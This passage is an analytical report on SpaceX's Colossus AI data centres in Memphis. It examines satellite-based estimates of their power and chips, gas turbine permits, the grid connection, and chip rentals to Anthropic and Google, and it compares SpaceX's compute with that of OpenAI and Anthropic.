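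If Musk was right in October that power and cooling were the main constraint, SpaceX may have installed racks that it could not yet switch on. New power supplies coming into use would then explain a jump of more than a gigawatt in one month. Morales' headline that SpaceX was building a 1.2 GW power plant "to bring systems fully online" fits this explanation. SpaceX might then pass 2 GW of nameplate capacity on schedule while a good part of it stood idle. The two sites together seem to have had about 1.6 GW running in early December, still short of the 2 GW that SpaceX had told investors to expect by the end of the year.

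If the doubling happens on time, Colossus 2 will reach 2.5 GW around 5 January. Colossus 1 would bring the total to about 2.85 GW, which is within Musk's October range but a few days late. That delay would be small for a project of this size, but it matters more in a six-month forecast. The new chips would arrive too late for the model Musk promised by the end of December, and SpaceX would have about eleven weeks to use them before late March, his date for taking the lead.

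## What outside observers found at the Memphis sites

SpaceX's figures for chips and power come from the company or from Musk, but outsiders can check them using satellite photographs, which anyone can buy. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the buildings need long rows of fans and coolers outside. Colossus 2 also makes its own electricity with gas turbines. Researchers count the fans, coolers and turbines in the photographs.

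### How outsiders measure a data centre

Epoch AI usually starts with the cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

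The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. A unit's true capacity can be as much as double or as little as half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it, but errors in practice have been smaller. Where Epoch AI could compare its model's results with another estimate, they were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1, which has both cooling towers and chillers, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW.

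When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips at a site, it estimates the site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, as in the worked conversion for Colossus 2. It trusts this method more than the cooling model. But the chip count usually comes from the company, so the method can't detect exaggeration.

Analysts also count turbines, which have tall exhaust stacks that are easy to see from above. The counts are fairly reliable, but to estimate capacity, analysts must also identify each turbine's model. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* put 59 turbines near Colossus 2 at about 1.3 GW in May, while SemiAnalysis put 69 at "more than 1.2 GW" in July. An ordinary photograph doesn't show whether a turbine is running, so Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage and thermal images to find out.

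Permits list exact models and ratings, but only for what a company may build. xAI had permission for 15 turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. Utility records are better evidence of how much power a site receives, and they can contradict the photographs. Cleanview concluded from a finished substation that Colossus 1 had 300 MW of grid power. But in August the Memphis utility, MLGW, was supplying less than 160 MW to both sites together, according to a Commercial Appeal report cited in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). If the report is right, Colossus 1 had about 360 MW including its 12 remaining turbines, barely more than its computing equipment alone can draw.

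Epoch AI believes that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 946 MW, that implies an 80% chance that the true value is between about 680 and 1,320 MW.

### Epoch AI's figures and SpaceX's chip count

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100 equivalents for the older site in June. That agrees with Musk's list of the site's chips, which comes to about 350 MW and the same number of H100 equivalents.

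Colossus 2 has changed much faster. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with what SpaceX or Musk had announced. The chip numbers are Epoch AI's H100e figures divided by 2.53.

| Date | IT power | H100e | Chips implied | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 chips |
| January 2026 | 239 MW | 278,000 | 110,000 | 1 GW |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 | 220,000 | 220,000 chips |
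| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 440,000 | At least 440,000 chips |
| September 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 440,000 | 550,000 chips |
| End of November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 584,000 | 990,000 chips scheduled |

The close agreement up to June is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI took the chip numbers and server power from SpaceX's prospectus. Those figures add up to about 830 MW of server power, which Epoch AI multiplied by 1.14 to get 946 MW. It used the photographs to test whether the site could support that load, and found enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW. Those two numbers are the independent part of the estimate, and they suggest that SpaceX's figure was about right or slightly high.

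They also support the 1.4 GW of nameplate capacity that SpaceX reported for the end of June. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites add up to 1.29 GW, about 8% less and well within its margin of error.

In September Musk's count was exactly 110,000 chips higher than Epoch AI's. SpaceX may have started running the extra chips after Epoch AI's photographs were taken. The August version of Epoch AI's Colossus 2 page relied on high-resolution images taken no later than 23 June, so Epoch AI's September count in effect described the site in early summer. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed the site at 946 MW on 6 November, behind an Amazon site that Anthropic uses.

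Musk may also have counted chips that weren't yet running, as he had done before. In January he announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI found cooling for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The announcement came with a figure of 550,000 chips, the same number Musk listed as deployed eight months later. Epoch AI estimates that the site didn't pass 1 GW until November.

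By 30 November Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW, which matches 钛媒体's unsourced figure. That much power implies about 584,000 chips, so SpaceX very probably had the 550,000 running by then. Unless the photographs were again several months old, SpaceX was still well short of the 2.2 GW that Musk's schedule required, even at the top of Epoch AI's usual range, 1.74 GW.

### How fast the buildings went up

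Musk's reputation for speed rests largely on Colossus 1. When xAI switched on its first 100,000 H100s there over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, he wrote that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*). That would put the start in early May, but Hetzner dates xAI's choice of Memphis to June, so it is unclear what Musk counted as the start. xAI set up the site in a disused Electrolux factory and brought in mobile gas generators because utilities had said power would take years.

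In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, an article for SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) attribute 300 MW to the 122-day build, but the 100,000 H100s installed in that time need only about 145 MW of IT power. The rest of the capacity came later. SpaceX says it doubled the site to 200,000 chips in another 92 days, while Epoch AI dates that milestone to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000 went online. SpaceX may be counting from a later date, when work on the expansion began.

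At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land around the end of February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were running by about 19 October, nearly eight months later. Colossus 1 took fewer days, but those chips had almost three times the computing power of the first H100s there. The next 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 took until April 2026. SpaceX then added 220,000 in about ten weeks, a rate of more than 90,000 a month.

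After June the pace seems to have dropped. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 144,000 more chips by the end of November, or 26,000 a month, compared with the 200,000 a month that Musk described in October. The exact timing is uncertain because it depends on when photographs were taken, and a block can wait for months and then start all at once. But the slowdown is large, and it came when SpaceX needed to accelerate to meet Musk's forecast.

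Construction continued quickly. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported in August that a new building called MiniHard, whose walls began to go up in March, would probably reach 450 to 500 MW within about five months. It was SpaceX's first large data centre on empty land, so the company couldn't save time by converting a warehouse. MiniHard appears to be Epoch AI's Building 3, which Epoch AI expected SpaceX to finish in February 2027, bringing the whole site to 1,531 MW. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1,246 MW suggests that SpaceX was ahead of that schedule, though slower than SemiAnalysis had expected. Some of the difference may be because a finished hall doesn't count as computing capacity until it has power and chips.

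*Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that by November SemiAnalysis had found 3.6 GW under construction across several SpaceX sites, including a plot in Mississippi called "Gun Range" that it expected to take about four months. The firm sells data on construction sites, power equipment and chips to the industry, and its articles on SpaceX repeatedly advertise those products. It gains when the expansion looks large and when its early predictions look right, though it doesn't need SpaceX to succeed. Its turbine counts deserve a good deal of trust, because they rest on dated photographs and other groups' counts fall between them. Its judgement that SpaceX can reach 10 GW or more by the end of 2027 is much harder to check, because it depends on lists of sites and generators that only paying customers can see.

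### Gas turbines and permits

According to Cleanview, Colossus 2 had no utility power in mid-2026. Its electricity came from turbines at a former Duke Energy power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, about a kilometre across the state line. Epoch AI thinks SpaceX may have put the turbines there to get approval faster, and SemiAnalysis describes the choice of site as a way to avoid permits.

The plant grew quickly. SemiAnalysis counted 27 turbines with about 495 MW of capacity in February 2026 and 69 with more than 1.2 GW in July. Cleanview counted 59 in mid-May. SemiAnalysis had reported in September 2025 that the rental company Solaris, xAI's main turbine supplier, expected its own fleet there and at Colossus 1 to pass 1.1 GW in the second quarter of 2027. SpaceX reached a similar total about a year earlier by adding turbines from other sources.

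Mississippi's environmental regulator let xAI run the turbines without permits because they sat on trailers. It treats such units as temporary and exempts them for up to a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that federal law counts them as stationary, since they can't move under their own power. In April it joined the civil rights group NAACP and the environmental law group Earthjustice in a lawsuit that accused xAI of running turbines without permits. The groups believed there were 33 turbines on the site, but the regulator then confirmed 46. In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, and xAI answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. By July, SpaceX had ten more.

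The dispute led to a deadline for removing the trailer-mounted turbines. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on a site for traders, reports that SpaceX agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, under an order agreed with the regulator on 30 July. The first removals could begin in August 2026. Jin gives the same final date, citing SpaceX's own description of the project.

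A permanent plant of 41 turbines will replace the trailer-mounted ones. Mississippi approved the plant in March and, Voltgrid News reports, later upheld the permit against a challenge. The plant's total capacity is only about 1.2 GW, roughly what the trailers already supplied, so Colossus 2 will have little or no extra power once SpaceX removes them. The plant can help the site grow only while both sets of turbines run together, and as of mid-May SpaceX had not installed any of the permanent ones.

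Noise has caused further trouble with neighbours. SpaceX is paying for sound walls and silencers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Musk has been trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to settle complaints and partly to house construction workers. These measures don't appear to have reduced the site's capacity.

### The connection to the grid

Because the trailers are due to leave, much of Colossus 2's growth depends on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that supplies the region. On 29 November Musk posted that SpaceX was connecting the site to TVA's network at 500 kilovolts and that the link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power".

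The utility has confirmed much less than Musk has claimed. On 20 August its board approved a request for more than 100 MW from MZX Tech, the SpaceX affiliate that owns the site, and Voltgrid News found no TVA statement about a larger amount. SpaceX has to build the lines and transformers itself, so it largely controlled the timing. A few days after Musk's post, The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that the two sides were officially linked. The connection therefore seems to be real, but Musk is still the only source for its size.

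A supply of almost a gigawatt is plausible. "More than 100 MW" is a minimum, and in May 2025 MLGW was already studying options of up to 1.1 GW for the site. A 500-kilovolt line would also be an odd choice for a load of only 100 MW. But TVA can increase a customer's supply in stages, so the full amount may not have been available in December even though the connection was live.

A gigawatt would also not be enough for the doubling that Musk promised on 6 December. Epoch AI usually assumes that a site like this needs 1.4 times its IT power in total, so an extra 1,246 MW of IT power would take about 1.7 GW. The TVA link could cover a little over half of that. The rest would have to come from new turbines at Southaven, which would need to be running before SpaceX removes the old ones.

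SpaceX has also installed batteries. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports 720 Tesla Megapacks in a satellite image from July. In September SpaceX put their planned capacity at 3.3 gigawatt-hours, and by November SemiAnalysis reported that it was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours. Batteries can cover short peaks in demand, so the turbines don't have to follow every swing as thousands of chips start and stop together, but they don't generate power. At full load, 3.3 gigawatt-hours would run a site with 550,000 of these chips for about two hours.

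### Cooling, chips and network links

Cooling was nearly as tight as power in June. Epoch AI estimated cooling capacity at 850 MW, slightly below its estimate for the turbines, though the difference is too small to mean much. It expected SpaceX to finish the arrays already under construction and build three more, bringing the total to about 1,390 MW by February 2027. Mobile coolers could supply the rest of the 1.5 GW it projected for the site. Cooling is easier to add than power because SpaceX can put the equipment beside its own buildings without a new transmission line or a gas turbine permit. Cooler weather also helps, since air-cooled equipment works least well on hot days and the autumn blocks were due from October onwards.

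Chip deliveries are harder to observe because satellites cannot image the inside of a hall, but spending gives a rough idea of them. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build, including chips. The two blocks due in November and December, totaling 440,000 GB300s, would need about 0.98 GW and so cost around $37 billion, which is within SpaceX's spending plan for the fourth quarter. Some of that planned spending is for rockets and other sites, so the match is loose, but it suggests that SpaceX was still buying chips at roughly the rate Musk had announced.

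The network determines how many chips SpaceX adds at a time. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, which travel between racks through optical fibres and switches. According to Jin, Musk said in September that SpaceX expands in units of 110,000 chips because only so many fibres can connect to the central switch. The blocks of 220,000 chips planned for the autumn each contain two of these units, and the 440,000-chip training cluster planned for 2027 contains four.

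This limit does little to slow growth in the total, since SpaceX can build another unit with its own switch beside the last one. It matters more for training, where a company may want as many chips as possible to work on one model. Splitting a run across several units requires links between them, which can be slower than the connections inside a unit. The limit also explains why chips may come into use in batches, since a hall with 80,000 chips installed may be unable to do the job SpaceX built it for until the rest of its unit is ready.

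### The limit in September

Electricity was most likely the tightest limit on computing power when Musk made his forecast. The 550,000 chips he listed need about 1.2 GW of IT power. On Epoch AI's assumption about cooling and losses, the whole site would need 1.7 GW at full load. The turbines at Southaven could produce about 1.2 to 1.3 GW. Data centres usually average 60 to 80% of their capacity, which would reduce average demand to between 1.0 and 1.35 GW. With batteries to cover the peaks, SpaceX could therefore just about have run all 550,000 chips, but with hardly any spare turbines to cover repairs.

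The power supply could not support the next block of another 220,000 GB300s, which would raise the full load to about 2.4 GW and demand to 1.4 GW even at 60% of capacity. Musk expected that block to start within a week, but the grid link was still two months away, and the agreed order already allowed for the removal of turbines.

Heffernan reached the same conclusion a week before Musk's forecast, writing that power was the "governor, not silicon". His argument was weaker because it relied mainly on the gap between Epoch AI's current and projected figures, which shows that SpaceX needed more power but not that it had enough chips. Later events are better evidence. Epoch AI's estimates show a modest increase during the autumn, well short of two full blocks, and Musk promised a sudden doubling only a week after he announced the TVA connection.

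Cooling remains the main alternative explanation, because the cooling capacity Epoch AI estimated for June would not have been enough for 550,000 chips either, and no outsider published a measurement of the site's load in September. SpaceX could have fixed a cooling shortage faster than a power shortage, though. If power was the limit, more chips from Nvidia would not have helped Grok that autumn, and SpaceX couldn't use the power it supplied to customers' chips for its own.

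## How much of its computing power SpaceX kept for its own models

By late September SpaceX was renting out roughly 60 to 70% of the computing power Musk had just listed, most of it to Anthropic. That left perhaps 180,000 to 280,000 of the 780,000 chips for Grok and SpaceX's other AI work. The range is wide because neither company has said how many chips Anthropic now rents, but the prices in their filings allow an estimate.

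### The rental agreements

SpaceX signed its first agreements with Anthropic on 3 May 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which it said had more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. By 12 June, when SpaceX published its final prospectus, the deal had grown to about 325,000 chips across both Memphis sites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings on these terms.

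Anthropic took GB200 chips at Colossus 2 during June and planned to use most of the rented capacity to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. With all 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 in the deal, Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 would have been about 95,000 chips, close to the 110,000 in each unit SpaceX builds.

Google signed a cloud deal with SpaceX on 5 June. According to the filing quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026), Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, with their processors and memory. The filing doesn't specify which Nvidia model. SpaceX had to deliver the chips by 30 September. If it still hadn't done so after a one-month grace period, Google could cancel, or take fewer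 chips for a proportionally lower fee.

The New York Times put Google's payments at roughly $800 million a month in November, according to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). The filing, which is the better source, gives $920 million, and *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) still cited that figure at the end of November. A late delivery could explain the lower figure, since $800 million would pay for about 96,000 chips at the contract rate, but this is a guess. The newspaper's figure may simply be less precise.

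A smaller customer, the start-up Reflection AI, rents GB300s for $150 million a month, Asianet Newsable reported.

Anthropic then expanded its deal. A 30 September headline on 华尔街见闻 put the total at up to $84.5 billion, about double the amount disclosed earlier. Anthropic's 26 October registration statement for its planned share sale put it at up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the computing power, which Anthropic expected in December. Either Anthropic ordered more in the weeks after Musk's forecast, or the September figure left out one of its agreements.

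| Customer | Chips | Price per month | Term | Either side can give 90 days' notice from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | About 325,000 (all of Colossus 1, part of Colossus 2) | $1.25 billion | May 2026 to May 2029 | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, October terms | Undisclosed | About $3.1 billion from December | Into 2029 | January 2027 and March 2027 (two agreements) |
| Google | About 110,000 | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | January 2027 |
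| Reflection AI | Undisclosed number of GB300s | $150 million | July 2026 through 2029 | October 2026 |

The October terms replace the June ones, so the two Anthropic prices should not be added together.

### What customers pay for a chip

Google's contract price is about $8,360 per chip per month, or $11.50 an hour. Anthropic's June price was $5.30 an hour, but most of its chips were older and slower. After adjusting for computing power, the price per H100e per hour was about $3.30 for Anthropic and about $4.50 for Google, assuming that Google's chips are GB200s or GB300s. Both prices are more than double the $1.30 to $1.60 typical of long-term contracts in August 2025.

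At Anthropic's June rate, a GB300 would cost about $8.40 an hour, so a reasonable range for the chips SpaceX has rented out since then is $8.40 to $11.50. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected SpaceX to charge $30 million to $50 million per megawatt per year, or $7.60 to $12.60 per GB300-hour. They also use $3 an hour as a conservative market price, but SpaceX must be charging Anthropic far more. At $3, the increase in Anthropic's monthly bill would pay for about 845,000 additional chips, and Colossus 2 had only about 584,000 running at the start of December.

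The number of additional chips follows from the price:

additional chips = increase in monthly payment ÷ (price per chip-hour × 730 hours)

Anthropic's monthly bill rises by $1.85 billion between June and December, which pays for 221,000 to 302,000 GB300s. Added to the original 325,000, these would give Anthropic between 546,000 and 627,000 chips. Reflection AI's payments cover another 18,000 to 24,000.

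Anthropic's September total is harder to estimate because its capacity was still growing. SpaceX's third-quarter report attributes 34.5% of revenue, about $5.03 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic had overtaken the US government. Anthropic's accounts support the identification, although they don't name the supplier. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that they show $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the same quarter.

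That is $1.68 billion a month, about $430 million more than the June price. The increase would pay for an average of 51,000 to 70,000 additional chips over the quarter. If SpaceX delivered them steadily, Anthropic would have had about twice that average number of additional chips by the end of September. The range for late September is therefore 51,000 to 139,000 additional chips.

### What was left for Grok

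The table takes SpaceX's total at four points and subtracts the chips it rented out. For September and for Musk's schedule, it uses Musk's own counts. For July and for the chips already running in December, it adds Colossus 1 to Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2. It assumes that Google had all its chips by the end of September, as the contract required.

| | Early July | Late September | December, chips already running | December, Musk's schedule |
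|---|---|---|---|---|
| All SpaceX chips | 670,000 | 780,000 | 814,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Anthropic | 325,000 | 376,000–464,000 | 546,000–627,000 | 546,000–627,000 |
| Google | few or none | 110,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| Reflection AI | 18,000–24,000 | 18,000–24,000 | 18,000–24,000 | 18,000–24,000 |
| **Left for SpaceX** | **321,000–327,000** | **182,000–276,000** | **53,000–140,000** | **679,000–766,000** |
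| H100e left | 0.8 million | 0.5–0.7 million | 0.1–0.4 million | 1.7–1.9 million |
| Share of SpaceX's computing power | 59% | 28–42% | 8–20% | 52–58% |

Between July and September, SpaceX added 110,000 chips but committed so many to customers that it had roughly 45,000 to 145,000 fewer for itself. When Musk forecast that SpaceX would take the lead, its own teams had about two of the five 110,000-chip units at Colossus 2 and nothing at Colossus 1. If the last 110,000 chips on his list weren't running yet, the teams had only about 70,000 to 165,000 chips.

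The two December columns differ so much because customers have first claim on the chips and SpaceX gets the remainder. Any delay in construction therefore mainly reduces the chips left for Grok, unless SpaceX delivers late to its customers. If 220,000 chips were missing at year-end, the planned total would fall by 15% but SpaceX's own share would fall by about 30%. The third column assumes that SpaceX supplied Anthropic in full from chips that were already running. SpaceX may instead have made Anthropic wait for the new power supply, which would have left more chips for Grok.

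If Colossus 2 doubles in early January as Musk promised, and SpaceX doesn't rent out the new chips, it would have about three times as many chips for its own models as in September. According to Kowalski, Musk said in late November that Google wanted more compute. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume that half of the capacity SpaceX adds in 2027 will go to the Grok and Cursor teams, but don't say why they chose half.

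The main uncertainty in these figures is price. Musk said in late November that large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive to rent while small deployments were getting cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). If Anthropic's newest chips cost more than Google's, Anthropic has fewer of them than the table shows. SpaceX may also have raised the price of the older chips when the two companies amended their agreements. If every chip were priced at Google's rate per H100e, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 490,000 chips, leaving SpaceX almost 200,000 in the third column.

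SpaceX can't use all the remaining chips for research, because it also needs them to answer Grok's users and run AI features on X, and the Cursor team uses them too. It hasn't published how it divides them, so the research compute behind the next Grok is smaller than the bottom rows of the table by an unknown amount.

### What Musk told his staff

SpaceX was already renting out most of its chips when The New York Times reported on 23 November that Musk had told staff the company was falling behind in AI. The report cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal's summary of the article, Musk said that the money each chip earned mattered more than benchmark scores, and that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out.

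Musk also reportedly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). The name seems to be a taunt rather than a business plan. Udinmwen adds that Musk called "wasting GPUs" a firing offence and sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which generates images and video.

These remarks come from unnamed sources, and a manager trying to spur on his engineers may exaggerate how badly they are doing. Still, the remarks are hard to reconcile with his public forecast two months earlier, and they are consistent with the accounts. The AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter. Without the payments from Anthropic and Reflection AI, about $2.1 billion remains, which covers Grok subscriptions, all of X's revenue and whatever Google paid during its ramp-up. That is at most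 $2,000 to $4,000 per month for each chip SpaceX had kept, compared with $8,360 from Google. The comparison is unfair to Grok, because a chip used for training earns nothing until the model is finished. But by the measure Musk reportedly gave his staff, renting out a chip was a better use of it than keeping it.

Reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue from rentals probably describe the fourth quarter. In the third quarter, the whole AI segment brought in 52% of revenue, so rentals alone were almost certainly below half. At December's prices, the three customers would pay about $4.2 billion a month, nearly as much as the whole company's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

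### Spare chips or a need for money

SpaceX said it rented out chips because it had more than it needed. Its prospectus called the Anthropic deal a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", and SpaceX was moving its training to Colossus 2 at the time. This explanation is believable for the older chips at Colossus 1, since SpaceX was about to double the number of chips at Colossus 2. Even after renting out Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, SpaceX had more computing power for its own models in July than all of Colossus 1 provided.

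Spare capacity explains the later rentals less well, because by the autumn SpaceX was promising customers its newest type of chip, probably including some chips that were not yet running. The sidelining of Grok Imagine also suggests that chips had become scarce inside the company, although Musk may have cut it only because it earned too little. His warning about wasted chips could mean that researchers had more than they could use well, or that they had too few to waste.

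The other explanation is that SpaceX needed the money. In May it had not yet sold shares to the public. It had begun the year with $24.7 billion in cash, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), and its first-quarter capital expenditure equalled about 40% of that. The contracts also let SpaceX show investors a large new source of revenue before the share sale. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the Google deal came a week before trading began. Fortune (2026) calculated that the two contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total revenue in 2025.

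The share sale raised enough cash that by the summer SpaceX didn't need rental income to keep building in the short term. But investor pressure grew. By early August the shares had fallen by about half from their peak of $211, and Nusca wrote that investors had little patience for higher spending without faster revenue growth. Musk also set a target of $100 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The three rental contracts would supply half of that at full delivery, and would cover about a third of SpaceX's planned fourth-quarter spending.

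The two explanations are compatible if Anthropic can earn more from a chip than SpaceX can. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic or OpenAI can earn more than $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling the output of its models. Google's contract brings SpaceX about $45 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic can therefore pay a very high rent and still profit, while Grok has too few paying customers to earn as much from the same chips. On this view, SpaceX had reason to rent out most of its computing power if it thought the rent would help the company more than another 100,000 chips would help Grok, even if it had no idle chips and wasn't short of cash.

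The contract dates support that reading. In May Musk stressed that the lease was short "because we might need the compute back", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He also wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice in August and had all 325,000 chips back by early November, in time to help with a model due by March. Instead it rented more computing power to Anthropic and agreed to later exit dates. That was an odd choice if Musk thought a chip shortage was keeping Grok behind, but he may have expected the autumn blocks to arrive on time and provide enough for both Anthropic and Grok.

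### What the 90-day notice lets SpaceX take back

Before late March 2027, Musk's date for taking the lead, SpaceX can take back almost none of the chips it rents out. The exception is the 18,000 to 24,000 chips rented to Reflection AI. SpaceX could give notice on that contract from October and get the chips back around the end of December at the earliest, at a cost of $150 million a month.

SpaceX could take back Google's chips from about 1 April at the earliest. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the first of Anthropic's two agreements could end in early April and the second at the end of May. The filings don't show how Anthropic's chips are divided between the two agreements, so it is unclear how many SpaceX would get back in April. Ending both would return 546,000 to 627,000 chips to SpaceX, including all of Colossus 1, but it would lose $3.1 billion a month. If it also gave up Google's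 $920 million a month, the total loss would be about $48 billion a year.

SpaceX could usually buy new chips with that money. By Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 110,000 new GB300s and their data centre would cost about $9.3 billion, which Google pays SpaceX in ten months. Taking back the chips it rents out would make sense only if SpaceX didn't have enough time or electricity to get new ones running. In the autumn it was short of both, but the contracts didn't yet let it cancel.

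Musk has other reasons not to cancel, including his July promise not to cut Anthropic off. SpaceX also has debts to service. 华尔街见闻 reported in a 26 October headline that, by Musk's account, SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion against its chips. At the 7.75% yield investors had reportedly expected, a year's interest would be about $3.1 billion, roughly equal to one month of Anthropic's rent at full delivery.

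Anthropic can also end the agreements by giving notice, which Ehsan calls the catch in the rental business. Anthropic says its short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts, and that it intends to replace the short-term capacity with long-term capacity as its own facilities open. Cape Fear Advisors expects the SpaceX agreements to be the first it gives up. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It was arguing that it shouldn't have to publish the contracts, so it had a reason to make the switch sound easy. But compute was scarce enough that SpaceX could probably find other tenants, though perhaps not at the same price. If it couldn't, the chips Anthropic gave up might go to Grok in April or May, which would be Grok's largest increase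 in computing power so far.

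## How much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic had, and how SpaceX compared

When Musk made his forecast, SpaceX had computing power equal to 500,000 to 700,000 H100s for its own models. OpenAI probably had five to ten times as much, and Anthropic three to six times. Neither lab published a total for September, so these ratios are based on forecasts, accounts and site measurements. The true figures could differ considerably, but SpaceX would still have the least computing power of the three under any plausible combination of figures.

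### The last common baseline

The most recent estimates covering all three companies are Epoch AI's for December 2025. SpaceXAI had the least computing power of the five American labs Epoch AI looked at. Google DeepMind ranked second with 1.58 million H100e, and Meta's AI lab ranked fourth with 1.00 million. The table also includes the 2024 estimates that Epoch AI made using similar methods.

| | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e | 90% range, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Main evidence |
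|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5 times | Its own power figures |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7 times | An OpenAI memo |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3 times | Chip counts at known sites |

To get the ranges, Epoch AI repeats each calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, then drops the lowest and highest 5% of the results.

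OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its capacity over several years. By its own figures, its capacity tripled during 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 GW, and more than tripled again during 2025, to 1.9 GW. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI estimates its computing power by assuming that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the calculation from the bill gives about 0.51 million. OpenAI's computing power may therefore have grown by a little over three times in 2025 instead of four and a half.

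Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it is based on the 1.4 GW in its rival's memo. Epoch AI estimates that about half of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. That lowers the average to 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e for 1,377 MW.

Site measurements support the result. At the end of 2025 Amazon was running about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at New Carlisle, Indiana, a campus it built for Anthropic. Another Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, had about 200,000 H100e. Anthropic also rented many Google and Nvidia chips, so a total above one million H100e is plausible. Because Anthropic is a competitor, OpenAI's memo is more likely to have understated its computing power than overstated it. If it did, SpaceXAI was further behind Anthropic than the table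 suggests.

The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX disclosed its chip counts. The two Colossus sites had 554,000 H100e, and smaller sites and cloud rentals added perhaps 61,000, for a total of about 615,000. Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000 because its figure includes a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's second block was already running by New Year. Even the top of the documentation's range, 787,000, is below the bottom of Anthropic's.

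At the end of 2024, xAI and Anthropic had about the same computing power. A year later, Anthropic had nearly twice as much as xAI. SpaceX's computing power grew more slowly than its rivals' in 2025, while Musk's case for taking the lead depends on SpaceX accelerating faster than they do.

### OpenAI by September 2026

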